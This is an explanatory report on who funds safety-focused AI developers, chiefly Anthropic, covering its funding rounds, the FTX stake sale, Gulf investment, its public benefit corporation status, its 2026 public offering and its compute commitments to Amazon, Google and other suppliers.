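# Who funds safety-focused AI companies, and what corporate stakes mean for their governance

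## What is a safety-focused AI company, and why does it need investors?

A safety-focused AI developer is a company that builds advanced AI models and states that making AI safe is its main purpose. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, is the best-documented example, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Another is Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. In 2025 the company described itself as having "one goal and one product", a safe AI far more capable than people. OpenAI also belongs in this group because its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose research was to benefit humanity as a whole, and added a business later.

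Safety companies are smaller firms that sell testing, security, monitoring or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model). Goodfire, for example, develops interpretability tools. Safety companies do not build frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. They raise money from investors too, but frontier developers need far more because they have to pay for compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models).

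The label "safety-focused" is based on the companies' own statements. Anthropic wrote its purpose into its charter and later reworded it, and neither version contains the word "safety". Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 version, which promised responsible development of AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives the purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

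Outsiders dispute the label "safety-focused". On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists among the signatories the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. The Center charged that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems) while pitching it to investors as an advantage. It also accused the company of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbying to weaken safety bills. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered a similar list from another critic, Nathan Calvin, in a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints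 in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei admitted some mistakes and pointed to choices that had cost the company money, such as strict biological safeguards and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Although anyone can check Anthropic's stated purpose, well-informed people judge differently whether its conduct lives up to it.

### Why build the technology at all?

Developers who think AI is dangerous give two reasons for working at the frontier: influence over the technology and research access to strong models. Amodei describes the first as a "race to the top", in which a company that shows how to build AI responsibly raises standards across the industry, and has far more influence if its own models are among the best. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) calls this a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories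 at the front. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues for research access on the grounds that some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers limited to small models could not find those dangers or test those methods. Critics object that another strong competitor gives every other developer a reason to hurry. The same Anthropic essay acknowledged that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called the trade-off difficult. The strength of the objection depends largely on whether powerful AI is coming regardless. If rivals would reach the same capabilities at about the same time anyway, a careful company at the front does little harm and may do some good. If its models and fundraising make those capabilities arrive sooner, it has gained influence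 over a danger it helped create. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so both sides have to guess what rivals would have done. Research access is the weaker reason for founding a company, since existing developers could open their models to outside researchers, whereas the influence Amodei describes requires a company that competes.

### What the frontier costs

To compete at the frontier, a company must spend as fast as its rivals. Anthropic noted in its 2023 essay that the computation used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and that training them still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. That comparison soon became outdated. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to the end of September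 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company also had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure.

These two numbers cover very different stretches of time, so setting one beside the other exaggerates the strain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule from a later amendment to the filing, which put the total at $900.9 billion:

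- $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026.
- $451.6 billion in all, including that first year, falls before the end of 2030.
- Almost all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's commitments. Through the end of 2030, the commitments average about $106 billion a year, more than 1.5 times that revenue. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing or find the difference elsewhere, and some of its agreements may require payment even for capacity it doesn't use. The $895 billion total also excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

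Amodei explained in December 2025 that a developer has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring, so it risks losing customers to competitors if it orders too little and being unable to pay if it orders too much. He said Anthropic plans around a pessimistic case, near the tenth percentile of its growth forecasts. Waiting is also expensive, because compute bought at short notice costs significantly more than capacity under Anthropic's multi-year deals. The company mainly blamed such purchases for its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter.

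Donations cannot cover sums like these. OpenAI's first backers announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015, a very large gift for a research laboratory, but Anthropic owes about seventy times as much within a single year. Far more money is available from investors than from donors, because investors hope to get back more than they put in.

Anthropic has used little of the money investors gave it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and that its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was positive. The money seems to have served mostly as a reserve. Such a reserve can reassure a supplier building a data centre for one customer that the customer can still pay in a bad year.

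### How a start-up sells shares

A start-up raises money by creating new shares and selling them, usually in several rounds, months or years apart. Suppose the founders hold 8 million shares. In the first round, a venture investor (a fund that buys shares in young private companies to sell later at a profit) pays $20 million for 2 million new shares, or $10 each. In the second round, another fund pays $100 million for 2.5 million new shares, or $40 each.

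| | Shares in existence | Valuation | Founders | First investor | Second investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round one | 10 million | $100 million | 80% ($80 million) | 20% ($20 million) | none |
| After round two | 12.5 million | $500 million | 64% ($320 million) | 16% ($80 million) | 20% ($100 million) |

The valuation is the latest share price multiplied by the total number of shares. It estimates the whole company's worth from what one buyer paid for a small part of it. The company has received only $120 million over the two rounds. Dilution is the fall in the founders' stake from 80% to 64%. That stake is worth four times as much on paper, but the founders have less say in the company. Two more rounds in which new investors take a fifth each would leave them with 41%, and if every share carried one vote, the investors together could outvote them. For a company with a mission,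 this loss of control is the basic risk of raising money, and it is why some companies separate economic rights (a share's claim on profits and sale value) from voting rights.

Investors in private companies usually buy preferred shares, which rank ahead of the founders' common shares when someone buys the company. Suppose the first investor has the right to take back its $20 million before anyone else gets money, and the company sells for $50 million before the second round. A 20% stake would bring only $10 million, so the investor takes its $20 million back and leaves the founders $30 million. If the company sold for $300 million, the investor would convert to common shares and take 20%, or $60 million. Preferred shares often come with a board seat or a veto over certain decisions, such as a sale of the company, so an investor with a small percentage can have a good deal of power. In most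 cases preferred shares convert to common shares when the company lists on an exchange, and the special rights lapse.

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. If a lender puts in $10 million with the right to convert at $20 a share, the note can become 500,000 shares. Once the shares are worth $40, the note is worth $20 million, and a company that carries it in its accounts at current value has to record the extra $10 million as a loss, although it has paid out no cash. Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter of 2026 was $23.3 billion, and most of that came from the rising value of its convertible notes. For the first nine months, ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment for financing agreements. Such losses reveal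 little about whether the business covers its costs, but they do measure the value that existing shareholders give up when noteholders receive shares for less than the market price.

A strategic investor is an operating company that invests for business reasons as well as for financial return. Amazon and Google, for example, both hold stakes in Anthropic and sell it compute. Such an investor can gain even if the shares do badly, because the start-up buys the investor's chips or cloud services. Some strategic investors pay in milestone tranches, which are instalments due only when the start-up meets a target. Anthropic's strategic investors mainly hold Class N stock, which has full economic rights and almost no votes.

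### What a public benefit corporation may do, and what it must do

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe duties to the corporation and its stockholders. They have wide freedom in daily business, but much less when a buyer offers a high price for the whole company. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's worth.

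A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that is free from part of this constraint. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI completed its conversion into one in October 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The statute does not weight or rank the three.

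Suppose tests on a new model reveal worrying behaviour, and a six-month delay would cost $5 billion in sales. The board of a PBC may delay the release but does not have to. Either way, its balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if they are informed and disinterested and if a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve of it. Owning stock does not by itself make a director "interested" for this purpose, so a founder with a fortune in shares can vote on the release.

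Only stockholders can enforce these provisions. Directors owe no duty under them to the people the public benefit is meant to serve, so someone harmed by an unsafe model would need other grounds to sue. Stockholders who want to enforce the balance must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Listing therefore makes a suit much easier to bring. In a company worth $1 trillion, a 2% stake would cost $20 billion, ten thousand times the listed-company threshold. Winning is still hard because the test is lenient. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when the director has no conflict of interest, and Delaware companies can shield their directors from personal damages for most other lapses. A stockholder who thinks the board is too cautious can sue on the same terms as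 one who thinks it is reckless.

The reporting duty is light too. At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress toward them. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or get outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June 2026 that some investors could still discount Anthropic's stock because the company is a PBC. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes if the public benefit becomes costly. The law leaves the decision at that point to the directors, so much depends on who can elect and remove them. In most companies the stockholders can, but at Anthropic a trust with no financial stake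 elects the majority of the board.

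## Who has invested in these companies, and how has the mix changed?

By the end of its public offering in November 2026, Anthropic had raised roughly $260 billion from outside investors. The first $704 million, less than 0.3% of that, came mostly from a small circle of wealthy people, several of whom had long worried about the dangers of AI. Venture firms followed, then Google and Amazon, then large asset managers and government-owned investment funds, and finally the general public.

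| Round | Date | Amount | Valuation after the round | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | May 2021 | $124 million | undisclosed | Jaan Tallinn |
| Series B | April 2022 | $580 million | undisclosed | Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX |
| Series C | May 2023 | $450 million | about $5 billion | Spark Capital |
| Series D | early 2024 | $750 million | about $18 billion | Menlo Ventures |
| Series E | March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed |
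| Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ, with Fidelity and Lightspeed |
| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue |
| Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Sequoia and others |
| Public offering | November 2026 | $93.5 billion | about $1.5 trillion | open to the public |

Most of the lead investors and amounts come from a Reuters list in KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Kando's *Corporate information*, a database entry, gives a Series C valuation of $4.55 billion before the new money, while press reports at the time put it closer to $4 billion. The table leaves out money that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia invested under separate agreements. Adding it to the rounds would count some of it twice, since Forge's *Anthropic stock* lists Amazon among the main investors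 in Series H.

### Backers who worried about AI

Jaan Tallinn, who led the first round, made his money as a co-founder of Skype. He then co-founded two organisations that study threats to human survival, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also bought shares in 2021. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, were already among the largest donors to AI safety research, through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, invested too.

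Tallinn had tried this before, as an early investor in the London laboratory DeepMind. Investors who fear a technology may hope that owning shares will give them access to the people building it and some influence over their hard choices. In 2023 Tallinn told the news site Semafor that he thought the strategy had failed. Whatever influence Anthropic's first backers had, later investors soon put in far more money than they did. Series H alone raised more than 500 times as much as Series A.

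### The FTX stake

Anthropic announced its second round, of $580 million, in April 2022. Companies belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested $500 million of it in shares without voting rights. Two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, as did Tallinn. Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members count advanced AI among the gravest risks.

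FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw deposits that the company no longer had. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The Anthropic shares passed to the bankruptcy estate, whose managers had to sell FTX's assets to repay customers and other creditors. They looked for a buyer in 2023 but halted the sale that June. The estate gained from the delay because Anthropic's share price was rising fast. By February 2024, when a Delaware judge approved a sale, newer investors had diluted the stake to just under 8%.

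The estate sold its stake in two blocks, at $30 a share. In March 2024, about two dozen buyers agreed to pay $884 million for about 29.5 million shares. ATIC Third International Investment Company, which belongs to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, agreed to pay the most, close to $500 million. Other buyers included the trading firm Jane Street, the Ford Foundation, and funds run by Fidelity. The estate sold the remaining 15 million or so shares a few months later for about $450 million, and the venture firm G Squared bought the most.

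In total, the estate received about $1.3 billion, roughly 2.7 times what FTX had paid. The same shares would have been worth about $26 billion in May 2026 at $589.01 each, the price Forge lists for the larger part of Series H. The estate's managers couldn't have foreseen that, and creditors who had already waited more than a year had good reason to want cash.

CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds. According to the same report, Dario and Daniela Amodei had the right to object to prospective buyers but did not plan to object to Mubadala. The choice of buyer mattered little in practice, since Anthropic received none of the money and the shares carried no votes. Still, the founders had treated two Gulf monarchies differently, and one of them now owned part of the company. The sale also showed a risk for any company that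 cares who owns it. When a large shareholder fails, its stake goes to the highest bidder unless the company has kept a right to refuse buyers.

### Venture firms, then Google and Amazon

Anthropic pitched investors in more commercial terms after FTX collapsed. In a deck that TechCrunch described in April 2023, the company argued that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. That argument is a strong reason to buy shares early, but it is also the kind of reasoning that critics of the "race to the top" fear. Spark Capital led the round that closed in May 2023, and its partner Yasmin Razavi joined the board. Menlo Ventures led the next round.

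Venture firms could not supply most of the money Anthropic needed in those years. Google had bought a stake of about 10% for about $300 million by early 2023, and that October it promised up to $2 billion more. Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023, brought its total to $4 billion the following March, and doubled that to $8 billion in November 2024. Over the same two years, the Series C and Series D rounds together raised $1.2 billion. Smaller corporate investors also included Salesforce's venture arm and the South Korean telephone company SK Telecom, which invested $100 million.

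Amazon and Google both greatly increased their commitments to Anthropic in April 2026. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more, while Google promised $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met certain milestones. Microsoft had committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025. All four companies also supply Anthropic with compute.

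### Asset managers and sovereign funds

By 2025 Anthropic's rounds had become too large for an ordinary venture fund to lead. Notable Capital, a Californian firm that joined Series E, was investing from a fund of just over $1 billion, whereas one round raised $13 billion. Fidelity, which manages mutual funds and retirement savings, co-led Series F. Baillie Gifford, an investment manager in Edinburgh, put in $1.5 billion over three rounds. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, put in more than $4.5 billion over Series F, G and H, making it one of the largest investors. Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026) puts GIC's stake after the public offering at about 1%, and CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reports that GIC intends to keep its shares.

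Many of these late investors paid large sums for small percentages. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that demand for Series H was so strong that it raised fears of dubious dealing in the private markets. A company in that position can choose its investors and refuse terms it dislikes. A year earlier, Amodei had been much less sure that Anthropic could be this selective.

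### The argument over Gulf money

In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. His main reason was the amount of capital available there. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and thought it would be substantially harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. Rivals were already taking Gulf money, including OpenAI, which received investment from the Abu Dhabi fund MGX in 2024. If Anthropic's plan for making AI safer requires it to compete at the frontier, turning down a large source of capital weakens that plan.

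Amodei addressed two objections in the same message. The investment would probably enrich dictators, which he called a real downside, but he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a hard principle to run a business on. He also expected accusations of hypocrisy, since he had argued publicly that democracies should lead in AI and had opposed building large AI data centres in the Gulf. He answered that a government could seize a huge cluster of chips on its soil or use it to gain military power, whereas a shareholder with no special rights has little more than a claim on profits. Anthropic would therefore accept only narrow, purely financial investments.

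Amodei himself raised the weak point in this defence, which is that an investor with no votes can still have influence if the company hopes for its money again next year. He called this soft power, and he worried that the largest sums might not be available without concessions. His answer was to find out how much Anthropic could raise without conceding anything and then hold firm. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has done so, because a concession of this kind may be only a criticism that an executive decides not to make.

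The Qatar Investment Authority invested in Series F, which closed less than two months after the message leaked. MGX co-led Series G in February 2026. By June, Nolan listed sovereign funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among Anthropic's backers, but none from Saudi Arabia.

Amodei's worry about soft power was probably less important by the end of 2026. The company could now sell shares to the public, and GIC owned about 1% after investing $4.5 billion, so a Gulf fund would have had to invest an enormous sum to own a stake large enough to matter. The objection to enriching authoritarian governments still applied, and if anything it grew stronger because the shares rose so much.

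### The public offering

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and initially sold 980 million of them for $81.3 billion. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy 147 million more. That brought the total to $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion, according to its closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale.

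Existing holders sold very little in the offering, only 23.6 million shares. The seven co-founders sold 3.38 million each, which adds up to almost exactly that total, so they seem to have been the only existing holders who sold. Each received about $280 million before fees and taxes, according to Varghese's *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic’s IPO?* (2026).

Many buyers paid more than $83. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* that hedge funds that had missed the offering bought at the opening price of $111.50. By the close of the second day, they had lost a fifth of their money on paper. Listing also ended Anthropic's power to turn buyers away, which it had used in 2024. In general, anyone may buy shares on Nasdaq, including a fund that the founders would once have refused.

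### Who owned Anthropic afterwards

The final prospectus gives the stakes of the two largest outside holders. The other percentages below follow from share counts and the offer price. All of them leave out the banks' 147 million extra shares, which lowered Amazon's and Google's stakes by about 0.15 percentage points each.

| Holder | Shares | Stake | Value at $83 | Paid in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
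| Amazon | 1.94 billion | 14.6% | $161 billion | about $18 billion |
| Google | 1.77 billion | 13.4% | $147 billion | about $33 billion |
| The seven founders together | about 1.67 billion | 12.6% | $139 billion | undisclosed |
| Buyers in the public offering | 0.98 billion | 7.4% | $81 billion | $81 billion |
| Everyone else | about 6.9 billion | 52% | about $570 billion | undisclosed |

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Google paid $33 billion for its stake, with about $23 billion invested before the IPO and $10 billion in the private sale alongside it. Amazon and Google together had a paper gain of roughly $260 billion.

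Early investors got far more of the company for their money than later ones. Public investors paid more than four times as much as Amazon for about half as large a stake. Amazon paid an average of less than about $9.30 a share, because its $18 billion also bought convertible notes that it has not yet turned into shares. If it converted all of them, it would own 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of the company. The notes' terms prevent this for now, since they allow conversion only while Amazon's stake is 12% or less.

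Anthropic has more than 400 venture investors, none of which holds more than 5%, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). ICONIQ's stake is worth more than $26 billion, Menlo's and Lightspeed's about $25 billion each, and Bessemer Venture Partners' about $10 billion. At the offer price, $25 billion is 2.3% of the existing shares, but Bloomberg reported that Menlo and Lightspeed each own less than 2%.

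The likely explanation is that there are two ways to count shares. Anthropic had about 13.25 billion shares after the offering and the private sale, worth $1.1 trillion at $83 each. The more common figure of $1.5 trillion is "fully diluted", meaning it also includes shares people have a right to receive later. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) counts about 1.8 billion employee stock options, at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards. Together with Amazon's notes, these explain most of the $400 billion gap. On the fully diluted count, Menlo and Lightspeed each own about 1.7%.

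The fuller count also includes employees' options and awards, which the ownership table does not show. These would come to about 16% of the company, more than Google's stake or the founders'. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, values them at $232 billion for roughly 5,300 employees, or about $44 million each on average, though early staff hold far more than recent hires. The people who test the models and decide whether they are ready for release also stand to gain or lose a great deal of money with the share price, although debates about investors and safety usually concern outsiders.

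### What venture investors hoped to earn

A venture fund expects many of its investments to fail, so it looks for companies that could repay it many times over. Suppose a fund thinks a start-up has a one-in-five chance of returning 15 times its money and will otherwise be worthless. On average, such investments return three times the money, even though most fail. The fund must also return cash to its own backers, often university endowments, foundations and pension funds, usually within about ten years, so it needs a way to sell its stakes.

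Before the offering, few people treated Anthropic as a safe bet. Bessemer's investors warned in an April 2024 memo that they could lose some or all of their money if the company missed its targets. Notable put about a tenth of the American part of its fund into Series E. At the time, Anthropic trailed OpenAI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong, cheap model. It was by far the highest valuation at which Notable had invested in its 25 years, and several of its backers had doubts, according to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026).

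At the offer price, Notable had made about 15 times its money in twenty months. Anthropic's valuation rose more, about 24-fold, over the same period because it included new shares issued to later investors and employees, which diluted Notable's stake. Faisal's headline gives a 15-fold gain for all three investors in the article, but the figure fits only Notable. GIC's 1% stake was worth between $11 billion and $15 billion, depending on which share count the percentage is based on, or roughly three times what the fund had paid. Investors who joined Series H six months before the offering had gained at most slightly more than 50%. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* reports that at least four venture firms stand to make ten times their money or more.

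Late investors also took a different risk. At the start of 2025, shortly before Series E, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $1 billion, so buyers paid about 60 times revenue for a business that might stall. By May 2026 revenue was $47 billion, and Series H buyers paid about 20 times revenue for a company that had shown it could sell. Many of them were asset managers, which are content with smaller gains. An investor who has already made 15 times its money can be relaxed about a delayed model release, but one who bought at $83 or $111.50 still needs the company to grow.

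### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars without a product to sell. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded the company in June 2024, arguing that building a single product and doing nothing else until it was finished would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. Three months later, with about ten employees, the company raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion from investors including the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global and SV Angel.

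In April 2025 Safe Superintelligence raised another $2 billion at a reported valuation of $32 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks. Reuters reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Nvidia had also invested, though neither disclosed the amount. Google had just agreed to sell the start-up access to its AI chips. On paper, the first investors had made about six times their money in seven months. The valuation rested on Sutskever's reputation and on research that nobody outside the company could examine.

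For the 2025 investors to earn ten times their money, Safe Superintelligence would have to be worth at least $320 billion. If their stakes were diluted as much as those of Anthropic's Series E investors, it would have to be worth more than $500 billion. A company without customers is unlikely to reach that value gradually, so these investors were betting on a research breakthrough. If none came, they might still have been able to sell the company for its talent. Meta tried to buy it in 2025, according to CNBC, but Sutskever refused. Gross then left for Meta, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

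In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that $3 billion goes further than it seems, because larger rivals spend much of their computing capacity on serving customers and product work. He also said that the plan to release nothing before superintelligence might change, partly because the world benefits from seeing powerful AI in use. A company without a product has no quarterly sales targets and no customers who want the next model quickly. But all its money must come from investors, so if the research takes longer than the money lasts, its independence will depend on whether they are willing to invest again. Anthropic has revenue and $100 billion or more in reserve, so it can more easily refuse an investor's demands, but to get that money it had to enter the commercial race that Safe Superintelligence set out to avoid.

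## What do cloud and chip companies give, and what do they get?

A cloud or chip company that invests in an AI developer usually also becomes its supplier. It pays cash for shares and reserves chips and data-centre space for the developer, and a cloud company may also sell the developer's models to its own customers. The developer promises to spend a minimum amount with the investor, pays a fee on models sold through the investor's cloud, and often runs its work on chips the investor designed. If the developer does well, the investor's shares in it rise in value.

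In the simplest compute-for-equity deal, a cloud company buys shares in a start-up, and the start-up spends all the money on renting the cloud company's chips. If the shares are priced at $10 billion and the chips, buildings and electricity cost the cloud company $6 billion, it has in effect bought $10 billion of shares for $6 billion, and it can report $10 billion of sales. The start-up has exchanged shares for computing that it would have had to buy from somebody. The deal suits both companies as long as the shares keep their value. If the start-up fails, the cloud company has spent $6 billion supplying a customer that paid only with the cloud company's own investment.

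Anthropic's deals are larger on the spending side, because it has promised its biggest investors several times what they put in.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

The sums for Amazon and Google come from the final prospectus, as Lichtenberg reports them. Google's investment includes the $10 billion of shares it bought at the public offering.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invested by November 2026 | about $18 billion | about $33 billion |
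| Minimum Anthropic must spend | $110 billion | about $121.3 billion |
| Period | May 2026 to April 2036 | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Average per year | $11 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Committed spending per dollar invested | about $6.10 | about $3.70 |

The ratios make the bargain look worse for Anthropic than it is. The $110 billion buys ten years of computing that Anthropic expects to need anyway, and much of the money will cover Amazon's costs. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made about 39 cents of operating profit on each dollar of sales in the third quarter of 2026, judging by the results in Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). At that margin, the contract would earn Amazon about $42 billion in profit over ten years, or $2.40 per dollar invested. The true figure is probably lower, since a customer of this size can negotiate a discount.

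Microsoft has invested less, but Anthropic's spending commitment is larger relative to the investment. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $47.2 billion with Microsoft by June 2033, while Microsoft has promised to invest about $6 billion.

Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. If it had spent only $90 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it would have to pay the remaining $20 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Anthropic can leave the three cloud agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement if Microsoft never delivers the capacity. The suppliers take a risk too, because they have to build the capacity first and Anthropic pays only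 as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

Some other large figures in the prospectus are maximums. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Adding maximums to minimums therefore overstates what Anthropic has to pay.

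### Reserved capacity and in-house chips

In return for its commitments, Anthropic gets more computing capacity than anyone could supply at short notice. In its May 2026 funding announcement, also published by GIC, the company listed up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The capacity arrives over several years, and The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon expected to have nearly one gigawatt running by the end of 2026.

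Much of this capacity uses the investors' own chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Amazon and Google developed these chips partly to depend less on Nvidia, whose processors most AI developers use. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company makes ten thousand or a million, so a very large user lowers the cost per chip. A leading developer that trains its models on Trainium also shows other buyers that the chip works.

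*现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of Amazon's October earnings call, reports that customers' revenue commitments for Amazon's in-house chips had risen more than twentyfold in a year. Anthropic isn't responsible for all of that growth, but AWS is its main training partner, and few other customers could use so many chips. Amazon plans to sell Trainium outside its own cloud from late 2027.

### Money that arrives on conditions

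Amazon and Google expanded their investments in April 2026 but deferred most of the money: up to $20 billion from Amazon (Anthropic, 2026) and up to $30 billion from Google. Part of it came in May, when the Series H round included $15 billion that cloud companies had already committed. Anthropic said $5 billion of this came from Amazon. The other $10 billion was probably Google's, since that would explain most of the $23 billion Google had invested before the public offering.

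The rest depends on milestones:

| Investor | What releases the money | Still available after the offering |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic's revenue, and conditions in certain compute agreements | $10 billion |
| Amazon | Computing capacity, in steps of $5 billion | $15 billion |
| AMD | Delivery and use of AMD's chips | $2.5 billion |
| Broadcom | Rent falling due on leased chips | up to $42 billion in notes |

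Google's targets are for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded them, but Google could defer a payment if Anthropic missed a target. Anthropic can request Google's money until December 2030. Amazon's milestones depend on how much computing capacity is in place under the two companies' contracts, so Amazon tends to pay as Anthropic's bills from Amazon grow. AMD, a chip maker that competes with Nvidia, agreed in July 2026 to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as AMD's chips arrive and go into use.

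All of these conditions reward growth. Suppose Anthropic held back a new model for six months because of a safety problem. Its revenue might miss Google's target, and it would need fewer chips, so money from several investors could come late just as sales suffered. But these sums are too small to force Anthropic to release the model. Google, Amazon and AMD together had $27.5 billion left to pay after the offering. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the accompanying private sale (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

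Outsiders can't judge how demanding the milestones are. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity units in the contracts it published. US rules let a company redact information that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors.

Amazon has an extra protection on its convertible notes, which are interest-free loans to Anthropic totalling $6.2 billion. When the notes fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by deducting it from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. Amazon would have little reason to do this while the shares are worth many times the loans. But if the shares collapsed and Anthropic ran short of cash, Amazon could get some of its money back without waiting for Anthropic to pay.

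### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom designs TPUs with Google. Anthropic has agreed to lease TPU capacity from Broadcom for five years for a total of about $125.2 billion, and Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward the rent. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* describes Broadcom as unusual among Anthropic's partners because it is supplier, landlord and lender at once.

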